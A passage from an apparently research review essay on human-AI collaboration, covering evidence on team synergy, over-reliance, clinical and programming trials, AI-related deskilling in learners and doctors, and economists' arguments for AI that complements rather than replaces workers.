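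One reviewer pointed out that hospitals and courts often keep people involved to catch rare, disastrous errors, not to raise average accuracy, and that a fault in one case in a thousand can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed and recommended measures that weight each error by the harm it does. Many of the experiments they had collected measured only overall accuracy, so the meta-analysis can't show whether people prevent disasters, and more studies of the same kind wouldn't either. People may not prevent them, since Bainbridge's operators were worst at monitoring when failures were rare.

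The systems were also old. Many were simple statistical models or image classifiers, and researchers posed as the AI in 65 of the comparisons. Average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in papers from 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues call a possible sign of progress. But if people had become much better at working with AI, their gain over working alone should have risen too, and it showed no clear trend: 0.64 in 2020, 0.60 in 2021, 0.58 in 2022 and 0.81 in 2023. Synergy may have risen instead because researchers started to choose tasks at which the AI was weaker.

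### Newer evidence on generative AI

The same team has since built a meta-analysis that updates itself. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents search for papers, judge whether they qualify and extract the figures. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all on generative AI. The gain over the human alone was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

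So the 2024 pattern holds for a nearly separate set of studies and a different kind of AI. The evidence on synergy is more limited, because only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. The agents could also have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions on full papers. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models.

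In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found a more favorable result. They analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Working alone, people got 55.5 percent right, GPT-4o 71 percent and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B 39 percent. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that people gained 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. The teams with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

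The finding for GPT-4o conflicts with *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, in which the model did better alone. Such comparisons can depend on how researchers question the AI when it works alone. A person working with the AI can ask again, give a hint or request a check. If the AI alone gets only one attempt, some of the apparent synergy may come from the extra attempts, and a program that made the AI check its own work might produce the same gain.

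### Why teams fall short

Wrong advice can greatly reduce even experts' accuracy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced over-relied on the suggestions less, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

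People also reject good advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists an experiment on deceptive hotel reviews in which people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI alone 87 percent and the two together 75 percent. People alone were practically guessing, so they had almost no basis for overruling the AI. If they rejected right and wrong advice at the same rate, they must have rejected about one recommendation in six to bring accuracy down from 87 to 75 percent.

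Many designers hoped that an AI's explanations would help people tell its good advice from its bad advice. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that explanations in earlier studies had brought people's scores closer to those of a much more accurate AI, which could happen if the explanations merely made people agree with it more often. They therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants could earn a bonus, but not by always following the AI.

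On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89 percent, better than either alone, which is synergy. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI scored 88 percent. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when that answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly canceled out. Even explanations written by a person didn't significantly improve on showing just the AI's answer and confidence.

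Riedl and Weidmann reanalyzed these data and found that on every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The teams achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the gain they would have made by always choosing the better of the person's and the AI's answers. On the logic questions, the teams' advantage over both people alone and the AI alone might not carry over to a different set of questions. People differed nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in their own judgment.

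In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. They apparently took fluent detail as a sign of knowledge, as they might with a human expert.

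### Designs that helped

Steyvers and colleagues then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as Li and Steyvers also report. Bansal and colleagues had tried a similar approach, in which people saw an argument for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI's uncertain answers less often, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve, because they still had to find a better answer when they distrusted the AI's.

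Other researchers have made people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues had some participants decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer, made others wait for it, and showed it to others only if they asked. These participants relied less on wrong advice than people who were simply given an answer and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that goes by customer satisfaction might remove those designs.

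Dividing the work has produced some of the largest gains, though from few experiments. The 2024 meta-analysis contains three:

| Who did what | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI classified the images it expected to judge better than a person and passed on the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Physical therapists gave the AI feedback on a patient, and the AI made the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
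| The AI summarized a post and a person edited the summary (scores out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The image classifier used the kind of deferral rule that Mozannar and Sontag studied, and beat the better partner by nine points. In the summary task, the person started from a draft worse than what they would have written unaided, and apparently didn't fix all its faults. Dividing a task therefore helps only if each partner gets the part they are better at. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the labor also showed more synergy, but they may have differed from the others in other ways too.

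A single design may not suit everyone. In *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025), people's experience and openness affected which types of explanation helped them guess locations in a geography game. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at inferring what the AI knew benefited more from working with it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. If that skill can be taught, training might help more than another change to the interface, as Engelbart would have expected.

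### Chess

Chess has the longest record of human-computer teams. In June 1998, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer during the match. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the computers had canceled out his advantage in calculating tactics. One match is a small sample, but the result resembles later findings that AI often helps weaker performers most.

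Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a 2005 online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. They used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov credited their skill in directing the programs and comparing the results, and concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong player with a worse one. People have quoted this ever since as a general lesson about AI, although it is based on one tournament.

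These teams kept an advantage over programs for years after programs had overtaken the best human players. People could still recognize positions that the programs misjudged, and choose a move when programs recommended different ones. As the programs improved, such positions became rarer, and a person who intervened was more likely to replace a good move with a worse one. In a 2017 tournament of this kind, a program playing alone reportedly finished first.

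Correspondence chess still lets players use computers and gives them days to study each move. In recent world championship finals, well over nine games in ten have ended in draws. People may still contribute something, perhaps by steering toward positions that are hard for an opponent's program, but with so many draws, their contribution would barely show in the results.

### Medicine

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists the predictions of an AI that read chest X-rays more accurately than most of them. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses, but access to the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, though both were based on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless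 radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

Swedish researchers tested a way to divide mammogram reading between AI and radiologists in a randomized trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a program scored each image for risk, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and that radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. The trial showed a large gain over radiologists alone in real patients, but it had no group in which the AI read alone, so it can't show synergy.

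Studies of language models in general diagnosis have followed a similar sequence. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent and those with only their usual resources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but the physicians who could use it mostly didn't benefit from its better answers.

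*From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial of 70 clinicians, redesigned the process. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case separately, and the AI then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments. Clinicians scored 85 percent if the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent if it gave its opinion second, compared with 75 percent using traditional resources. Clinicians without AI scored almost the same in both trials, so the new process probably explains some of the larger gain, though the AI and the cases also differed. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference from the teams' scores, but there was no sign of synergy.

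Few studies have compared clinicians working with and without a large language model. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025, but *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed comparisons of this kind. Across two of them, the average gain in diagnosis and management scores was 4.9 percentage points, but the expected range in a new setting was from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Clinicians saved no time overall. Their documentation improved, but about 26 to 36 percent of it still contained factual errors.

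*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical rule to combine diagnoses from physicians and several language models. The combined diagnoses were more accurate than those from groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models made different kinds of errors. Nobody had to decide whom to trust, so the method avoided both over-reliance and under-reliance. However, it requires several opinions on every case, which is seldom practical for a hospital's routine cases, and the study tested it on written case descriptions, not patients.

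### Programming

Researchers have studied programmers intensively, partly for the reasons that led Engelbart to start with them. Most of these studies compare programmers who use AI with programmers who don't. They don't test the AI working alone, so they can measure a gain over the human but not synergy.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who knew their projects well and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

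The result applies to experts working on familiar code with tools that are now obsolete. It may also understate how much AI helped them at the time. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had held back important or daunting tasks from the study because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The gap between what developers felt and what the researchers measured is probably the more lasting finding, since it casts doubt on surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

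METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a larger follow-up that began in August 2025. METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for developers who had taken part before, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Both intervals include no effect. By then, many more developers were withholding from the study the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many also had several agents working at once, so the time for one task no longer measured how much they got done. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, but its experiment could not establish by how much.

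Later researchers have counted output instead. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share the company later reversed did not rise. This offers some reassurance about quality, but developers told to double their output may split their work into smaller changes, and a company doesn't reverse every faulty change.

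*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Besides writing code, developers have to decide what to build, and review, test and fix the code. If writing code took 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and programmers wrote it 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changed, releases would rise by about 30 percent.

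A delay in reviewing could explain much of the difference. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites records on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work. Individual output rose, but time spent on reviews, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster. Programmers may also have written more code that nobody needed. The lack of extra downloads fits this, though people have limited time for new software, however good it is.

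The same caution applies inside AI companies. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents at least doubled what a researcher achieves if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. In a survey, METR (2026) found that technical workers typically thought AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates.

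For a company deciding whether to keep programmers on a task, the most important comparison is the missing one, between AI alone and programmers working with AI. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro advises organizations to test people alone, AI alone and both together, because many overestimate how well their current arrangement works. Testing AI alone has become easier now that an AI agent can finish many programming jobs without help.

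### Whether synergy is a passing stage

The arithmetic of overriding suggests that a better AI leaves less room for synergy. If so, synergy may be temporary on any fixed task. The 2024 meta-analysis is consistent with this, but it compares different tasks, not the same task over time. Chess is the best example of a single task that researchers and players can follow for decades, and teams did eventually lose their advantage in it.

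Teams of humans and chess programs were still winning eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so an AI can surpass the best human long before human help becomes useless. This gap may be much shorter in other fields, because AI now improves faster than chess programs did. By the time researchers have recruited doctors, run a trial and published it, the model they tested is often obsolete.

Chess also differs from most work in that the rules and the goal never change and both partners see the whole board. By contrast, a doctor who talks to a patient may learn something that isn't in the records, though the patient could also talk to the AI.

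People also move on to harder tasks as the AI takes over easier ones. A programmer who can no longer improve an AI's code for a single function may still improve its plan for a large system. Synergy may therefore disappear from one task after another while people keep finding it in new ones. Whether this continues depends on how quickly AI learns the new tasks, which experiments on old tasks can't show. Researchers could at least measure how fast synergy is changing by giving the same cases every year to people, to the newest AI and to the two working together.

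## Whether assistance leaves people more able or more dependent

Most experiments on human-AI teams score people while the AI is present, so a high score doesn't show whether people are learning from the AI or losing the ability to do the task without it.

### Three outcomes behind one score

Suppose an architect uses a program that checks designs for glare. His designs may have fewer faults while he has the program. He may also get better at spotting glare himself, so that he does well when the program is down. Or he may come to understand the problem better, for example by seeing why a window's angle matters more than its size on a particular site.

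Each of these can happen without the others. If he accepts every correction, his designs will improve, but he may learn nothing. If he memorizes a rule of thumb, he will do better unaided without knowing why the rule works. If he watches a simulation of the sun crossing his building, he may understand the glare well but still be unable to calculate it by hand.

Engelbart's definition of augmentation includes understanding the problem, so better output alone doesn't satisfy it. But someone who understood more only while using a computer would still count as augmented.

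To find out whether people have learned from working with AI, researchers have to test them without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They tended to improve less when the AI's help replaced their own reasoning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial of 117 people by Fan and colleagues, in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned or could apply elsewhere.

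### Outsourcing thought and changing it

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) draws a related distinction between two uses of a computer, cognitive outsourcing and cognitive transformation. In cognitive outsourcing, a person gives the computer a question, such as which Go move is best, and receives an answer. In cognitive transformation, a person learns new ways of representing things and new operations to perform on them, and begins to think with these. Algebra and maps changed people's thinking in this way long before computers. A Photoshop user can think of applying the clone stamp to a layer, which nobody could have thought before such programs existed.

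Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel image of a letter takes 4,096 numbers to describe, but a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts can produce the letter from 40. To make a control for boldness, someone picks a few bold fonts and a few ordinary ones. The program averages each of the 40 numbers across each group and subtracts the ordinary averages from the bold ones. It can then add the difference to any font's numbers to make that font bolder.

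Suppose each font is described by two numbers instead of 40, and that bold fonts average (0.9, 0.2) and ordinary ones (0.3, 0.4). The difference is (0.6, −0.2). Adding half of it to a font at (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.8, 0.4), a somewhat bolder version of that font. Users can make a control for any other quality by choosing their own examples.

The network learned from professional fonts to make a capital A bolder by lowering the crossbar and thickening the outer strokes faster than the inner ones. This keeps the letter legible, whereas thickening every stroke equally would soon fill in the hole at the top. Someone who plays with the control can notice this and start to think about letters in terms of the spaces they enclose. A program that used the same network to deliver a finished bold font would give the designer only the font. Whether a tool replaces people's thinking or changes how they think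 can therefore depend on its interface as much as on the AI behind it.

Carter and Nielsen did not test whether people learned anything about fonts from the tool, and a user could easily move the control without noticing what happens to the A. They acknowledged that the principle was only implicit in the network, and thought a better system would bring it to the user's attention. People can also learn something false from such a control. In some models of faces, adding a smile made a face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training photographs.

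The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* gives the abacus as an example of a tool that people can internalize. Practiced users can calculate by picturing the beads, so they keep much of the benefit even without the abacus. A pocket calculator gives the same answers with less effort, but using one doesn't build a comparable skill.

### Doctors after routine use of AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they then switched it on or off according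 to the date. The study compared only examinations done without AI, in roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations before and 22.4 percent after. The 95 percent interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, nearly doubling the number of examinations. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying more than before.

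Lost skill may not be the whole explanation. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had AI. That difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, either the doctors lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else made adenomas harder to find in the second period. The doctors averaged about 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time in which to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

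*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) reports no such decline at another center, which put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who had often found adenomas before the center introduced AI continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. This study wasn't randomized either, so it remains uncertain whether AI weakens this skill. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare how they all perform without it.

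### Randomized trials with learners

Researchers can randomize learners more easily than hospital staff. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with about 1,000 Turkish high-school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 freely while practicing math. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave some of 585 people an AI for fraction problems and then took it away. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers write code with an unfamiliar programming library. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a new topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The table compares people who had AI with people who didn't. The figures for Bastani's trial come from *Faster Completion, Less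 Learning* (2026).

| Trial | While AI was available | Afterward, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | 48% better at practice problems | 17% worse on the exam |
| Liu and colleagues | Solved more problems | Solved 71% of problems, against 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | About two minutes faster, possibly by chance | 50% on a quiz, against 67% |
| Contractor and Reyes | Essays about 8% better | 63.5% on a test, against 56.3%; a week later, 53.9% against 50.0% |

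The last row shows that losing ability is not inevitable, though the gain after a week could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other experiments and also found a gain in unaided test scores, of 0.19 standard deviations, just below the conventional threshold for a small effect. Many of those experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average is weaker evidence about the ordinary chatbots that most students use.

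The developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial and the students in Contractor and Reyes's trial both used GPT-4o, but with opposite results. The trials differed in many ways, including what participants thought their goal was. The developers knew a quiz would follow but were told to finish the coding as fast as they could. The students were told that their main task was to learn.

Study time may also explain much of the difference between trials. Contractor and Reyes's students studied for about 33 minutes whether or not they used AI, whereas people outside a laboratory often use AI to finish sooner. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with ChatGPT spent 5.9 minutes on one task, and those without AI spent 11.4. The 29 students who used ChatGPT scored 89 percent on the programming tasks, compared with 69 percent for the 26 who didn't. On a memory test two days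 later, the ChatGPT users scored 39 percent and the others 52 percent, and 41 percent of the ChatGPT users couldn't recall a single line of the code, compared with 4 percent of the others.

Strömberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in a non-randomized study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), homework scores rose after students adopted AI, but closed-book exam scores fell. The loss was concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest. Contractor and Reyes note that AI users who spent as long on homework as other students did just as well on the exams. Part of the harm may therefore come from studying less rather than from using AI.

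### Go and chess professionals

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to grade 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The professionals chose significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more previously unrecorded moves, and these became associated with better play.

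Players may not consult a program during a tournament game, so this is a gain in unaided ability. Like the Polish study, this one compares periods, but over decades instead of months, so a temporary disturbance is a less likely explanation. Professionals can memorize the openings a program plays most often, which would improve their moves without deepening their understanding much. But in an earlier analysis, Shin and colleagues found that players had improved mainly once they could run a program themselves and see which continuations it analyzed, and that watching its finished games had helped much less.

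In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess players ideas that the AI system AlphaZero had discovered. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for these ideas, representing each as a direction in the network's internal numbers, much like Carter and Nielsen's control for boldness. They kept an idea only if a second network could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Four leading grandmasters then attempted positions that illustrated the ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves, and attempted new positions of the same kind.

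All four did better on the new positions. With so few players and no comparison group, practice could explain some of the improvement. The grandmasters also saw moves and variations but no explanation in words, so their better choices don't prove that they grasped the intended ideas. Still, the study is a rare attempt to teach people what a superhuman program has learned, and it suggests that even the best players can learn from one in a short time.

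### What the designs that teach have in common

The grandmasters had to commit to a move before they saw AlphaZero's. Other designs that teach also leave much of the work to the learner. Bastani and colleagues gave some students a second version of GPT-4, which withheld the solution and offered hints that teachers had prepared. This largely removed the harm to exam scores, though these students did no better than those who had practiced without AI.

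Contractor and Reyes collected six experiments that randomly steered learners toward different ways of using the same AI, for example by requiring them to take notes. Four raised later test scores compared with less guided use. In one exception, written advice made students paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. The other exception tested a programming tutor that gave advice but withheld the solution. According to *Knowledge Markers* (2026), students did better on the exercise with either this tutor or an ordinary language model than without AI, but they didn't learn more. Withholding the answer may therefore be useful, but it isn't enough to make people learn.

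How people choose to use an unrestricted AI is also associated with how much they learn. Anthropic reports that in Shen and Tamkin's study there, four developers who delegated all the coding averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and corrected their own errors averaged 65 percent and took only two and a half minutes longer. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had the AI write for them submitted much better essays than students without AI, but had no advantage when they wrote without it a week later. These people chose their own methods, so the more interested ones may have asked better questions and also learned more.

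People also need a reason to learn. In Contractor and Reyes's mathematical model, a student who lets an AI write the essay can no longer improve it by working harder, so only a student who values the knowledge itself has much reason to keep working. Go professionals can't let AI choose their moves in a tournament, so they benefit only from what they remember and understand. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 competitive programmers. The patterns were consistent with the idea that supervised contests that ban AI admit people who use it to support their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practicing. A company that judges its staff only on finished work gives them no comparable reason to learn.

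### Solving as a proxy for understanding

Before AI, even students who cared only about grades had to learn something to earn them, so grades worked as a proxy for learning. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), by 25 Fields Medal winners, makes a similar argument about research, where solving problems was a proxy for understanding. A person's solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, and other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until it was suitable for a textbook.

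AI can now produce the solution without anyone going through this process. The medalists complain that the results often appear in a rush, before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. They also note that they often give students a problem mainly to develop the students' skills. They accept that AI could speed up real mathematical understanding, but they don't regard a faster supply of true and false statements as understanding.

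In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already use theorems they don't fully understand, and that some proofs are too long for one person to absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding is the goal but says that universities rewarded people for the number of papers they published long before AI. Both criticisms are fair, and they suggest that solving problems was already an imperfect proxy for understanding, but neither shows that the proxy still works when a machine solves the problems.

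Mathematicians could study a machine's proofs the way Go professionals study a program's moves. A Go player can soon test what they learned by playing without the program, but a mathematician may have to wait years for an equally clear test.

### When a lost skill matters

Nguyen also argues that people needn't mourn skills that technology makes obsolete. Finding a ship's longitude once took great expertise, and now anyone can do it with GPS. If a tool is reliable and always available, being unable to work without it does little harm.

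The colonoscopy figures can illustrate how much availability matters. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that AI adds 8.1 points whenever it is on and, by weakening doctors' skills, lowers the rate by 6 points whenever it is off. Doctors would then find adenomas in more patients overall than if they had never used AI, provided they used it in more than 6/(6 + 8.1), or about 43 percent, of examinations. If they always used it, the lost skill would never lower detection. If they had to practice without it, they would miss adenomas that AI would have helped them find in about 8 of every 100 patients they practiced on.

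Average performance is a poor guide if the tool tends to fail when the stakes are highest. A ship's officer who can't navigate without GPS may manage for years, then lose the signal near rocks. This is a version of Bainbridge's irony, that automation takes away the practice an operator needs to take over from it.

Nguyen's argument also fails if the tool is reliable only because a person catches its mistakes. The developers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise an AI programmer. This objection would be much weaker if another program could find those errors better than any developer.

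An experienced developer who forgets the details of a library still knows what good code looks like, but a beginner who has always delegated may never have acquired that judgment, so a refresher course can't restore it. Most of the trials last hours or days, so they don't show whether people who learn with AI acquire this judgment later or in some other way.

Even a reliable tool can't replace a skill when having that skill is part of what the person wanted. A sailor who wants the ship's longitude can get it from GPS, but a mathematician who wants to understand why a theorem is true may get only part of that understanding from a correct proof.

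## The case for complementing people rather than replacing them

People can keep their skills and still lose the income from them if employers no longer need anyone to use those skills. Several economists therefore want inventors and companies to favor AI that makes people's work more valuable over AI that does the work in their place.

### Bargaining power and the Turing Trap

In 1950 Turing proposed testing a machine by whether its answers could pass for a person's. In *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers have concentrated too much on imitating people. When a machine can do a worker's job, the employer no longer needs the worker, who loses the power to insist on a good wage. Income moves to the machine's owners, and political influence tends to follow. People who have lost both income and influence are trapped because they have no way to improve their position.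 If a machine instead lets workers do something new, the employer still needs them, and they can demand a share of the value created.

Brynjolfsson also argues that a company can't own what its engineers know, and that no single person knows enough to run even a medium-sized business. Useful knowledge has therefore been spread among many people, giving each of them some influence. But once a company has put that knowledge into software, the company can own, copy and sell it.

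*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the idea of a Turing Trap obscures the possibility of democratic control over technology. It also asks why people contest the automation of office work when they often accept it in factories. Brynjolfsson agrees that a fully automated economy could share its wealth widely, but he thinks people whose work was no longer needed would struggle to defend their share. He points to free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the workers who lost out, but the winners mostly didn't. This is a good reason to distrust promises of redistribution, though some are kept. In many democracies, retired people have protected their pensions by voting, even though they produce little for the market.

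Augmentation protects workers only while machines can't do the human part of the job. Brynjolfsson cites his earlier study of 950 occupations, which found none where machine learning could do every task. But that study dates from 2018, and AI can now do far more.

He doesn't oppose automation, which raises productivity just as augmentation does. It also lowers prices and can free people from work they dislike. When Anthropic asked Claude users what they hoped an AI economy would look like, just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their jobs. About as many wanted to collaborate with AI on meaningful work, or hoped for careers that still mattered.

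Brynjolfsson illustrates the limits of automation by imagining that the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, including herding, pottery and bloodletting. They would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, not from cheaper versions of old ones. This is a good argument for inventing new things but a weaker one for employing people to make them, since an AI that discovered and manufactured a new medicine by itself would also create something the Greeks lacked.

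### Whether companies automate too much

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that inventors can develop AI in several directions and that the market favors automation too heavily. A company that replaces a hundred workers counts their wages as savings but doesn't count the harm to their families and towns, where job losses can lead to addiction and early death. Past investment in automation also makes further automation easier, and many AI researchers consider their field's highest goal to be a machine that surpasses people at everything.

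Taxes may also encourage companies to automate. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and a machine that does the same job costs $52,000. If payroll taxes add $5,000 to the cost of the worker and nothing to the cost of the machine, the company saves $3,000 by automating, even though the machine costs more before tax. Brynjolfsson notes that in 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37 percent on wages but 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Companies also spend too little on training, because a trained worker can leave for a competitor.

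History suggests that the kind of technology people invent matters to workers. Labor's share of the value added in US manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016, and Acemoglu and his colleagues associate the decline with automation. In the economy as a whole, new kinds of work have counteracted automation. About six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But after 1980, much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, so it did little for factory and office workers without degrees. These figures show who gained and lost, but not how much automation would have been best.

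Acemoglu and his colleagues consider nine policies, including changing the tax code, investing in AI for health care and education, and protecting workers' rights to their expertise. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) replies that technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable for governments to steer, because they depend on millions of business decisions. This is a strong objection to subsidizing particular products as good for workers, but a much weaker one to taxing labor and equipment more equally, which doesn't require predicting which products will help. Brynjolfsson prefers broad incentives to mandates for a similar reason, since it can be hard to tell in practice whether a technology complements workers or replaces them.

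### How one tool can help some workers and harm others

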